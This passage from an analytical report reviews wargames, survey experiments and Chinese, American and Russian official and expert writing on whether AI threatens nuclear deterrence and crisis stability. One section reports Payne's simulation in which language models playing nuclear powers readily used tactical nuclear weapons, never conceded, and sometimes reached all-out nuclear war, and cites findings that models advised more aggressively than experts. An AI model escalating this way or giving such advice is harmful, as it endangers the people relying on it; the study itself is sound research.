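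The groups did not differ significantly in their mix of responses, how escalatory those responses were, which parts of Purple's military network they attacked, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. The only significant difference came in the third round, when players who knew about Purple's AI favoured limited strikes and those who did not know favoured a stronger conventional attack. The uninformed players called this "escalating to de-escalate". They hoped to end the fighting by showing resolve, and they stayed below the nuclear threshold.

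CSIS concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own" and that the players' behaviour runs counter to claims that AI creates a security dilemma. The game was too small to support these conclusions. If ignorance of Purple's AI had raised the share of players choosing a forceful response from 30% to 50%, a standard test with about 15 players in each group would have detected the difference at most one time in five. The test would be likely to detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30% to 80%. Players in each room also talked to one another, so one persuasive player could have changed several answers.

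The significant result needs similar caution because CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups. Even if knowledge of Purple's AI had no effect, six independent comparisons would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5% level.

The design also left out the central fear about AI and nuclear stability, that a rival's AI might find a country's missiles or submarines. CSIS gave both countries a second-strike capability and did not tell players that Purple's AI might threaten Green's. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the game could not compare responses to rivals with and without it. It tested whether uncertainty about a rival's AI changes behaviour when both deterrents are secure. Jervis's theory would predict a fairly mild effect in that case.

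The players' discussions are more informative than the statistical tests. Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the region. Players who did not know about Purple's AI faced a small security dilemma. They worried that Purple would see the sensors as a threat and deploy forces in response, but they went ahead because they decided they needed the information. In the same round, these players were probing Purple to find out what it could do, and 60% of their choices were at level 3 on the escalation scale, compared with 36% in the other group.

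Players who knew about Purple's AI were more interested in attacking the systems that supported its leaders' decisions. They hoped this would slow the crisis and give people time to think. They were wary of hitting data centres, which often share sites with power and telecommunications equipment, because civilian deaths could widen the war. Some players in the other group worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software working from old information and giving worse advice.

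CSIS argues that because wars are rare, an algorithm trained on past events should treat an increase in surveillance as routine rather than as a sign of war. This depends on the training data. Developers of nuclear warning systems have to rely on simulations, and they choose how often an attack occurs in them. An algorithm that learned to treat war as very unlikely could also miss the start of a real one.

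### When players think the first to AGI wins

RAND has run a much larger series of exercises, called Infinite Potential, on crises that might occur on the way to AGI. Rich Girven, a team member, counts 52 two-hour sessions on nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session. Participants play senior American officials. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, and the group recommends a course of action to the president.

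Two Moonshots, which RAND has run six times, is the scenario closest to a contest between nuclear powers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises the discussions. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

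Participants disagreed about what China would gain by reaching AGI first. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI development but undermine strategic and crisis stability with China.

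Participants' existing views about safety also shaped which policies they supported in response to the same two messages. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American work. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

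This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that expecting a large and lasting shift in power makes attack more tempting. But RAND did not assign beliefs to participants at random. People who distrust China may be more inclined both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to favour confrontation. If so, changing their view of AGI might not change their recommendation. RAND could test this by telling half the groups that an AGI lead would probably last ten years and the other half six months. If the first half then chose riskier policies, the belief would be the likely cause.

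Participants also had to judge two claims they could not check. China's 12-month target might have been unrealistic, and the American company had a reason to exaggerate because it was asking for help. Participants wanted the government to be able to establish quickly whether a claimed breakthrough was real and whether its advantages would last. They also debated what was holding American companies back, and often recommended capital investment, looser energy regulation and access to sensitive or classified data. China could see these measures as a state-backed bid for dominance, even if the people proposing them considered them entirely domestic.

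Participants discussed and recommended a course of action, but the exercise did not include a Chinese team's response. Two Moonshots can therefore show how people playing American officials might come to accept greater risks to stability, but not whether a rival would respond as they expected.

### When a government falls behind

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams compete over several turns. Usually two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its AI research effort, without seeing the other teams' choices. A team can also keep its own choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, taking account of each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power.

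*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The teams were racing towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the industrial revolution did. They often split into American and Chinese blocs, and the losing side used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. The facilitators became much more worried about direct military conflict over AI as they ran more games.

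Teams also used force earlier in some games, mostly over Taiwan, and this sometimes disrupted the supply of chips. This slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. Espionage was widespread, and theft of AI models or algorithms was among the most common events across all the games. When teams agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common.

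The losing side's use of force resembles the preventive attacks in Powell's models, but the game's rules gave players some of the beliefs that make such an attack attractive. Players could see from a technology tree, which set out the possible advances in order, that a most advanced level existed and roughly how to reach it. The game also had formal conditions for winning and losing, so a player whose team was about to lose had little reason to save its forces. Real leaders do not know whether a decisive level exists, and a country that comes second still has a future to protect.

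In many games the teams reached radically transformative AI at about the same time, with no single winner. Some teams that were behind may therefore have been reacting to a gap that would soon have closed. The designers could test this by replaying the same position with different information about how long the leader's advantage would last.

The three facilitators had helped design the game, decided the outcome of players' actions, and were among the paper's four authors. They worked partly from memory. They had completed written records for 17 of the 43 games, which a colleague used to refresh their memories before they compared notes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the resulting biases. Their method is reasonable for finding patterns worth studying, but a statement that something "often" happened is much weaker evidence than a count made by people with no part in the game.

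The players were also drawn from a narrow group. Twenty-one games took place in the United Kingdom and seven in the United States. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players were working in AI development or governance or training to do so. Five games were held at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually concerned about AI risk. Both the players' backgrounds and *Intelligence Rising* itself, which is partly intended to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, may have made a disastrous race seem like the natural outcome.

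The facilitators came to think that good outcomes often require an agreement that guarantees each government's autonomy, whatever its political system. This conclusion is less obviously built into the rules. They also became more willing to accept China "winning" the race if such a guarantee were in place. Patell and Guest reach a similar view by reasoning from the commitment problem, but the game did not show how to make the guarantee believable.

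### Whether an automated nuclear threat is easier to believe

Survey experiments use much simpler scenarios but can include far more people. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether a nuclear threat is more effective when a computer would carry it out. If Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons to protect its conquest of a small country, NATO might doubt that any Russian leader would carry out the threat and invite nuclear retaliation. A computer would not reconsider unless programmed to. Handing over the decision could therefore make the threat more believable, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the car.

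In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. People control the launch in one version, while in the other AI systems will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the second the automated system is switched on.

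Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times.

| Participants | Belief that Russia would carry out its threat | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 British citizens, September 2023 | About 12 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 British citizens, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
| 117 members of the British parliament, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation |

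In the first experiment, 20% of people strongly opposed defying an automated threat, compared with 11% for a threat under human control. The automated version included an explicit statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz thought this statement might have exaggerated the effect, so they removed it for the next two experiments. In the second experiment, people still found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

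The members of parliament were less willing to defy the automated version of the threat, even though they thought Russia equally likely to carry out either version. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated system, and so more anxious to avoid the worst case. They may also have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down from an unprecedented automated system. The design could also have contributed, because each member saw both versions, and the comparison may encourage people to give different answers. Schwartz and Horowitz do, however, cite research that supports this method.

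The effect was modest in any case. Nine percentage points is a change of roughly ten members out of 117, and between 42% and 47% of the public in the first experiment supported defying Putin whichever version they read. People in that experiment also thought an accidental launch was about 13 points more likely with the automated system. The members of parliament saw no significant difference in the risk of accidents, which weakens the expectation that fear of accidents will keep politicians from automating.

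For a state with a vulnerable deterrent, the coercive value of automating nuclear launch may matter less than its other benefits. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, suggest three reasons for automating. A state may fear a decapitating attack, as Soviet leaders did when they built Perimeter. It may expect AI to speed up conventional war so much that it could lose before it can respond. Or it may be losing a conventional war and turn to nuclear threats to avoid defeat.

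A hypothetical example shows how much vulnerability could matter. Suppose a leader values winning a dispute at 1 and an accidental nuclear war at −100, and thinks automation would raise the chance of winning by 9 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.09, so automation is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 0.09% chance of an accidental war. Now suppose the leader also sees a 1% chance of a disarming first strike, values that at −100 too, and thinks automation would deter it. The expected gain rises to 1.09, and the leader would accept an added accident risk of nearly 1.1%, about twelve times as much.

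The survey experiments tested only the first of these benefits, using an aggressive threat by a state with a large arsenal. No participants were asked to decide on behalf of a state that feared a first strike. The experiments provide some evidence that automation could be useful for coercion, but none about whether a vulnerable government would choose to automate, as Horowitz's earlier hypothesis predicts.

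In a real crisis, the threatening state would also have to persuade its enemy that the system existed. It would probably not share the computer code, because that could reveal a weakness, and it would have a motive to bluff. Intelligence agencies might find out the truth, but they could not offer the certainty that Schwartz and Horowitz gave their participants, so the effect could be smaller in practice. However, Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even a reasonable possibility that the system is active might make a government consider backing down.

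### Advice from machines and games between them

A player's own AI can also change a crisis. Between August 2023 and November 2024, the Hoover Institution at Stanford University ran a game set during a confrontation between the United States and China over Taiwan. In *AI GONE AWRY Game*, Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas asked participants from government, the armed forces, industry and academia how best to use a new AI tool as tension rose. This bears on whether people trust machine advice under pressure rather than on how they fear an enemy's AI.

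Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how language models handle a crisis, which matters if armed forces are going to take advice from them. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a competition for resources, a threat to a regime's survival and mutual fear of a first strike.

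Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words so that the models could not simply pick a number on a scale. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised act. Only the model whose action had changed was told that it was an accident.

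In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or raised its nuclear alert level. The models used nuclear weapons far more readily than any government has since 1945.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

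Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so one appearance changes these percentages by about seven points. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times through accidents added by the simulation, although it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of all choices. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than giving way, or that the models treated every concession as ruinous to their reputation.

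Deadlines appeared to change GPT-5.2's behavior greatly. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one, and its win rate against other models rose from 0% to 75%. In one game with a deadline, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he cannot completely separate the effects of time pressure and story. A fixed last turn also has the same drawback as the end of *Intelligence Rising*, because a losing player has nothing left to save.

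Payne tested models, which had no country, family or career to lose, so the results cannot be read as forecasts of what human leaders would do. The models' training data also probably included the classic works on deterrence. When Claude, playing a declining power, wrote that accepting its rival's gains would set off losses around the world, it may have been repeating a familiar argument from that literature, so such agreement with theory is not independent evidence for it.

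The simulation did not directly test fear of a rival's AI either. Payne gave the two sides different military strengths and leadership styles, but did not vary how much AI the opponent had or whether that AI could find hidden missiles. The results are more relevant to how governments use AI in their own crisis planning. According to Payne, an earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues also found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis, and very sensitive to how the researchers described the situation. A government that relied on such advice could become more dangerous to its rival without any change in its weapons.

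### Comparing the designs

The studies differ most in what they allowed to vary. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, calls for "analytic" wargames, which control the conditions and repeat the game often enough for statistical tests. CSIS controlled the conditions but had few players, while *Intelligence Rising* ran many games with little control. The survey experiments combined control with many respondents, but they reduced a nuclear crisis to a few paragraphs and some questions.

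| Study | What differed between groups or games | Did AI threaten the player's nuclear deterrent? |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Whether players knew how much AI the rival had | No; both sides had a second-strike capability |
| Predd and colleagues | The participants and what they believed | Not directly; the danger was that China would reach AGI first |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Players, facilitators and the course of each game | Not directly; the danger was losing the race |
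| Schwartz and Horowitz | Whether a computer controlled the rival's threat | No; AI made the threat automatic |
| Payne | Models, scenarios and deadlines | No |

None of these studies compared players who were told that a rival's AI could find most of their nuclear weapons with players who were told it could not. That comparison matters most for the argument about AI and strategic stability.

Another weakness of all the human studies is their choice of players. CSIS wanted more players from outside the United States in future games, RAND's participants played American officials, and Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British respondents. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes newer exercises with 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France, but these dealt with the misuse of AI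 rather than a rival power's AI. None of these groups can stand in for leaders in Beijing, Moscow, New Delhi or Islamabad, who may judge both AI and American intentions differently.

Role-playing does not remove this difficulty. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* found that even American players struggled to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Playing a Chinese leader convincingly must be harder still. In CSIS's *Red Kraken* exercise in July 2026, members of Congress instead faced an AI agent playing Beijing in a Taiwan crisis, while they played Washington. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Those records show what China has written and done, but not what its leaders would fear in a new situation. Payne's results also suggest that a different model might have played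 Beijing very differently.

None of the participants could lose anything real, whereas a leader who orders a strike may die within days. This might make players more reckless, though professionals who expect colleagues to judge them may be more cautious than they would be in private. According to another article in War on the Rocks, games are valuable largely because they show how and why people reach their decisions, which researchers can explore by questioning players afterwards. For example, the CSIS discussions of surveillance revealed a risk that did not appear in the statistical comparison.

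The clearest recurring theme is the desire for better information about a rival's AI. It came up among the CSIS players and in RAND's discussions, and espionage was common in *Intelligence Rising*. In all three, people who were unsure what a rival could do tried to find out, and in two their methods could have alarmed that rival. This supports AI Frontiers' argument that intelligence gathering is both necessary and dangerous.

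Beliefs about winning and losing also affected how players acted in several games. RAND's participants took greater risks with stability when they expected a first-mover advantage, and losing sides in *Intelligence Rising* sometimes used force. GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when a deadline made defeat final. These results are consistent, but the games were designed in ways that gave players much of their reason for alarm, by announcing a race, a final level of technology or a last turn.

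Uncertainty had no consistent effect. In the CSIS game, players who knew less about the rival's AI hit back harder. If Schwartz and Horowitz's explanation is right, uncertainty about an automated system made backing down more attractive to British members of parliament. The results may differ because the CSIS players were already at war and hoped to end it with a show of strength, while the members of parliament could still avoid a nuclear attack by staying out.

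In a direct test, researchers would give players different intelligence reports about how many of their own missiles a rival's AI could find, then record whether the players raised their alert level, ordered more weapons, delegated launch authority or attacked. If 10% of players would raise the alert level after a reassuring report and 20% after an alarming one, researchers would need about 200 players in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports 119 participants across ten runs of another RAND scenario, on an AI-generated virus, so a test using ordinary tabletop exercises would need more than three times as many participants as that series. Researchers could easily reach that number with a survey, then use smaller games to examine how people argued about the reports.

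## Official texts and expert accounts of what each side fears

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the best evidence of what governments fear from a rival's AI is what their officials and strategists write. American officials mostly write about winning a race, while Chinese military researchers write about whether their missiles would survive. AI matters to many of these researchers because it could improve weapons they already feared.

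### The American language of a race

In September 2026 President Donald Trump summed up the American position as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote him and add that his administration wants "global AI dominance". The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race".

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but cannot set policy, had gone further in 2024, recommending a "Manhattan Project-like" programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in secret, and the United States used the bomb three weeks after first testing it. An official in Beijing could therefore reasonably read the recommendation as a plan for a weapon, even if the Commission was thinking mainly of economic growth.

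Much of this language is aimed at Americans. According to Rendall and colleagues, critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has likewise stressed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A foreign government cannot easily tell a slogan against regulation from a statement of strategy, and would be rash to assume that a president's words mean nothing.

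These statements are about AI in general, but some statements by American defence officials bear more directly on a rival's deterrent. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the Under Secretary of War for Policy, as saying the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options that advantage us". He was discussing how to manage nuclear escalation in a conventional war between great powers and did not mention AI in that remark. Trump presented the Golden Dome programme as a better defence against aircraft and missiles.

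American analysts also recommend policies that work against each other. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) advises Washington to constrain China's progress in military AI, keep U.S. military AI at the cutting edge, and negotiate confidence-building measures with Beijing. Each recommendation is sensible if China is the side to guard against, but Chinese officials would have to trust that Washington was negotiating in good faith while it pursued the other two policies.

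Americans have their own fears about Chinese AI, mostly about conventional war. At a defence forum in December 2026, Senator Mike Rounds said that over the past year China had brought AI into the networks that link its sensors to weapons at "a lot faster pace than we could have imagined". *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that such networks help Chinese forces find and hit important targets at very long range, which used to be an American advantage.

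### What Chinese writers say threatens their deterrent

In an arms control white paper of November 2025, the Chinese government says that China "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race" and promises to keep its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *China's Nuclear Buildup*).

Military and academic authors are more forthcoming. Chris Buckley of the New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies for an article in November 2026. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that researchers warned AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese nuclear missiles faster. Two of the researchers, at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes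 to "90 seconds or less".

The earlier example of a mobile launcher shows why this might be alarming. In that example, a warhead arrived 30 minutes after the launcher was sighted, and the attacker needed at least 25 warheads to be sure of hitting it. If the decision took 20 of those minutes, cutting it to 90 seconds would reduce the minimum to four warheads. But a government planning a first strike would have made its main decision beforehand, so the president's thinking time might not matter. The important delay would be the time needed to send a launcher's new position to a missile. The two researchers also wrote about what the United States could do rather than what it has done.

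Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026) surveys this literature in more detail. It cites a 2025 article by Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao on how American military AI would affect stability between China and the United States. By Yuan's account, they argue that AI-enabled surveillance could find China's nuclear launchers on land and at sea, and that long-range precision weapons, nuclear or conventional, could then destroy them. AI could also give American missile defences more accurate early warning. Other Chinese authors worry that neither side could understand the basis for the other's AI-assisted decisions, which would add to the uncertainty in a crisis.

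China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* reports that analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology argued in 2021 that AI-enabled cyberattacks could paralyse a country's nuclear systems before it had time to find out who was responsible. They thought this would increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons, especially in a country that launches on warning. A commentary the same year in the army's newspaper, the PLA Daily, warned that drone swarms could get through air defences and strike first, and called the result "unilaterally assured destruction".

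Some Chinese experts doubt all this. They point out that drones with conventional explosives can do little damage to a reinforced silo and have a shorter range than ballistic missiles. They add that launchers can be hidden in mountain caves and that no navy could deploy enough underwater drones to search a large part of the ocean. Horowitz and other Western sceptics raise similar objections.

Other Chinese complaints are about US missile defence. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* describes an argument much like the one Soviet leaders made about SDI, that interceptors could stop the few missiles left after a US first strike. Washington has replied that its homeland defences are defensive and not directed at China. Chinese scholars, including Guo Xiaobing of the Institute of Contemporary International Relations, have since criticised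 Golden Dome on similar grounds.

| Chinese writers | What they fear | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Yan, National Defense University, 2018 | Long-range precision conventional weapons | Not named |
| Commentary in the PLA Daily, 2021 | Drone swarms that strike first | Central |
| National University of Defense Technology analysts, 2021 | Cyberattacks that paralyse nuclear systems | Central |
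| Ding and Jiang, 2025 | Surveillance, precision strikes and missile defence | Makes all three work better |
| Academy of Military Science researchers | Much faster American nuclear decisions | Central |
| Scholars writing on American missile defence | Interceptors that stop the few surviving missiles | Not named |

Fears that do not involve AI seem to matter more. Zhao and Stefanovich (2023), in *Missile Defense and the Strategic Relationship*, judged that China saw American missile defence as a greater potential threat to its deterrent than any other American capability. Zhang, drawing on Chinese-language sources, similarly thinks China is building up its nuclear forces mainly because it fears they would not survive American counterforce weapons and missile defences.

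Zhang finds that Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary after 2011 and settled the scale of the new force during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016, years before the current AI boom. As with Perimeter, fear of a newer technology cannot be the original cause, though it could still affect how large the force becomes.

General frontier AI is largely missing from these accounts. The experts in China Brief's survey discuss surveillance, drones, cyberattack and early warning, but not AGI. Stanciuc reports that the American lead in advanced chips adds to Chinese worries, but the source is Jacob Stokes, an American analyst. There is therefore much more support in Chinese nuclear experts' writing for a fear of AI that helps find missiles than for the scenario in which China attacks data centres to stop an American superintelligence, which has little.

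US and Chinese experts share at least one fear. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a dialogue between the two countries whose members worry that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network. The affected government might have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. This danger would exist whichever country led in AI, and even if both governments had complete confidence in their missiles.

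### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Chinese leaders want military AI. At the Communist Party's 2022 congress, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. Chinese strategists call the wider project "intelligentisation", and Yuan describes their hope of "overtaking on the curve", or passing the United States at a turning point in technology. The armed forces are also trying to buy it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of purchasing requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024 for command, intelligence, surveillance, targeting and related work.

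These programmes do not require AGI, let alone superintelligence. A network that spots ships needs good sensors and reliable recognition software. American politicians who cite such programmes as proof that China is racing to superintelligence are confusing two different goals.

Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign of such a race and say that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are still missing. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors probably believe it, while others work in a technology industry that benefits from competitive policies, much as Soviet weapons designers benefited from SDI.

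There is some evidence on the other side. An NBC News report of October 2025, which Rendall and colleagues also cite, found that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. According to Stanciuc, an American commission said in November 2026 that China's military was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips. The military would want those chips for a superintelligence project, but also for analysing satellite images.

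China's published timetable does not suggest a race to superintelligence. Its armed forces treat 2035 as a milestone in their modernisation and aim to become a "world-class" military by mid-century. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years would probably set earlier dates. However, Beijing chose these dates before much of the recent progress in AI, and it would have good reason to conceal a crash programme. The lack of public signs is therefore only moderate evidence against a race, but it still outweighs the evidence for one, most of which is not about superintelligence.

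Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold that it is already in a race with the United States. As in the RAND model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate has reason enough to do the same, so American claims about China could encourage a race even if they are wrong.

### Russia, India and Pakistan

Russian leaders talk about AI much as Trump does. In 2017 President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) collects this and later statements. In 2021 Putin called for AI to support commanders' decisions at all levels, and in 2022 he said it should extend to every tier of military decision-making. Experts at a Defence Ministry research centre wrote in 2021 that decisions about strategic nuclear forces needed AI to analyse the changing situation, with officials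 making the final choice.

These statements mostly reflect a fear of falling behind. Zatsepina cites the analyst Samuel Bendett, who finds that Russia already worries about lagging behind the United States and China in AI-enabled warfare. She connects this worry with the Soviet ambition to "catch up and overtake" the United States, which helped justify the Cold War arms build-up. Russian officials also describe Western military AI as a threat to strategic stability, but in the statements she quotes, neither Putin nor the Defence Ministry says that AI will expose Russia's missiles. This differs from the Chinese literature, perhaps partly because Russia has a much larger arsenal.

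Russian specialists have worried for longer about non-nuclear weapons in general. In *Entanglement*, Topychkanov, Zhao and Li brought together Russian and Chinese teams to study how such weapons could endanger nuclear forces and their support systems. They did so because almost everyone who had debated the danger until then was American.

Perry World House cites the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan as an example of growing nuclear risk. Its account stresses how quickly the conflict led to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, and AI plays no part in that account. Neighbours whose aircraft can reach each other's bases have reason to worry about their nuclear forces even without AI. Horowitz suggests that Pakistan might be tempted by automation, but this is an outsider's inference from the country's position. A statement by Pakistani officials would be much better evidence.

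### How one system can look defensive and threatening

In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) traces much of the mistrust between China and the United States to disagreements about whether a system is aggressive, even when both governments agree about what it does. Each side thinks the other has the more dangerous nuclear strategy and sees its own as a response.

According to Zhao, mainstream Chinese analysts judge a strategy by whether the state uses nuclear weapons to deal with non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. They think the United States does both and China does neither. China says it would never use nuclear weapons first, while the United States keeps the option of doing so in extreme circumstances. American policy also includes damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an enemy's retaliation could do. American academic debates about whether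 the United States could disarm its rivals, of the kind Lieber and Press revived, have made Chinese analysts more suspicious.

American strategists instead ask what a state might gain by threatening to use nuclear weapons, and they tend to expect China to behave like any other nuclear power. They think China, if it were losing a conventional war, might threaten nuclear escalation to make the United States back down. They therefore see China's growing and largely unexplained arsenal as a means of coercion, despite Beijing's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

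An American AI system that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite images would be defensive by the American test, because it could save American cities if China used nuclear weapons and might discourage China from threatening to use them. The same system would count as helping the United States fight and win a nuclear war by the Chinese test. Better information about the software would not settle the disagreement, and it might increase Chinese fears by showing that the system worked.

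AI that screens early-warning data could give Chinese leaders more time and help them reject false alarms, but it could also support launch on warning, which the US Defense Department believes China is preparing for. Beijing could regard this as consistent with its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, since it would fire only after an enemy had launched. But American planners have to allow for the possibility that the warning would be false, and that China would then use nuclear weapons first without anyone having decided to break the promise.

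The usual Russian word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". Zatsepina explains that Western deterrence relies mainly on fear of a future response, while *sderzhivanie* includes acting early to limit what an enemy can do. It covers conventional weapons, information and diplomacy as well as nuclear threats. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy also stresses keeping an adversary uncertain about the "scale, time and place" of retaliation.

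Zatsepina argues that AI could make such differences more dangerous. A decision aid built on Western assumptions might misread a Russian move meant to restrain NATO as preparation for an attack, and a busy commander might trust it because it seemed objective. Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces. Developers could train a system on Russian doctrine, which might make it better than a hurried official at recognising an unfamiliar signal, but Russia's deliberate ambiguity would make that training difficult.

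People already misread each other badly without AI. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a private crisis simulation, which Swaine helped to organise, in which the American team thought it was showing restraint but the Chinese team saw it preparing for combat. A Carnegie Endowment study (2020) found the disagreement about American motives for missile defence to be "genuine and deeply rooted". *The Risks of Getting Russian and Chinese Nuclear Strategy Wrong* (Cunningham and Ven Bruusgaard, 2026) warns of similar misunderstandings about when Russia or China might use nuclear weapons first.

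Zhao describes some of this as a classic security dilemma. His topics for discussion include missile defence, outer space and the promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but not AI. If he has chosen the right topics, AI is making an existing quarrel worse, and an American promise about AI that did not also limit interceptors and precision weapons would address only part of Beijing's worries.

### How far to trust the texts

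Chinese studies of AI and nuclear weapons are mostly written by researchers who think the subject is important, because those who don't usually write about something else. A review of 100 such studies can therefore show that the fear exists and what form it takes, but not how common it is.

The surveys also overlap. Yuan and China Brief both draw on commentary in the PLA Daily of 20 July 2021 and apparently also on the article by Ding and Jiang. All of China Brief's doubts about drones come from a single journal in 2020. A reader who counts each survey as separate evidence will overestimate how much evidence there is. The footnote to Yuan's claim that American military AI would undermine crisis stability and drive an arms race reads only "Chinese sources here", apparently a placeholder.

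Some of the ideas may also have passed from American research to Chinese research and back. Yuan cites Horowitz, an American, alongside a Chinese author when he describes the risks that Chinese analysts see. Chinese researchers read American work on vulnerable deterrents, and American researchers then cite the Chinese writings as evidence that the fear is real. The fear may well be real, but agreement between the two literatures is weaker evidence of it than it appears, because they draw on each other.

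Propaganda is a problem mainly in official documents. China writes its white papers for foreign readers, and it benefits if they believe that American policy forced it to build more weapons. Articles in Chinese technical journals are less likely to be propaganda. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 of them, from 2020 to 2022, in which officers, engineers and academics discussed China's difficulties with military AI. Someone writing only propaganda would not publicize these difficulties, though an officer might do so to seek a larger budget.

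Chinese experts may also be wrong about the United States. An older study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that they overestimated American military AI and sometimes relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. The study compared their discussions to American fears of a "missile gap" during the Cold War. A mistaken fear can still matter if the people who hold it influence policy.

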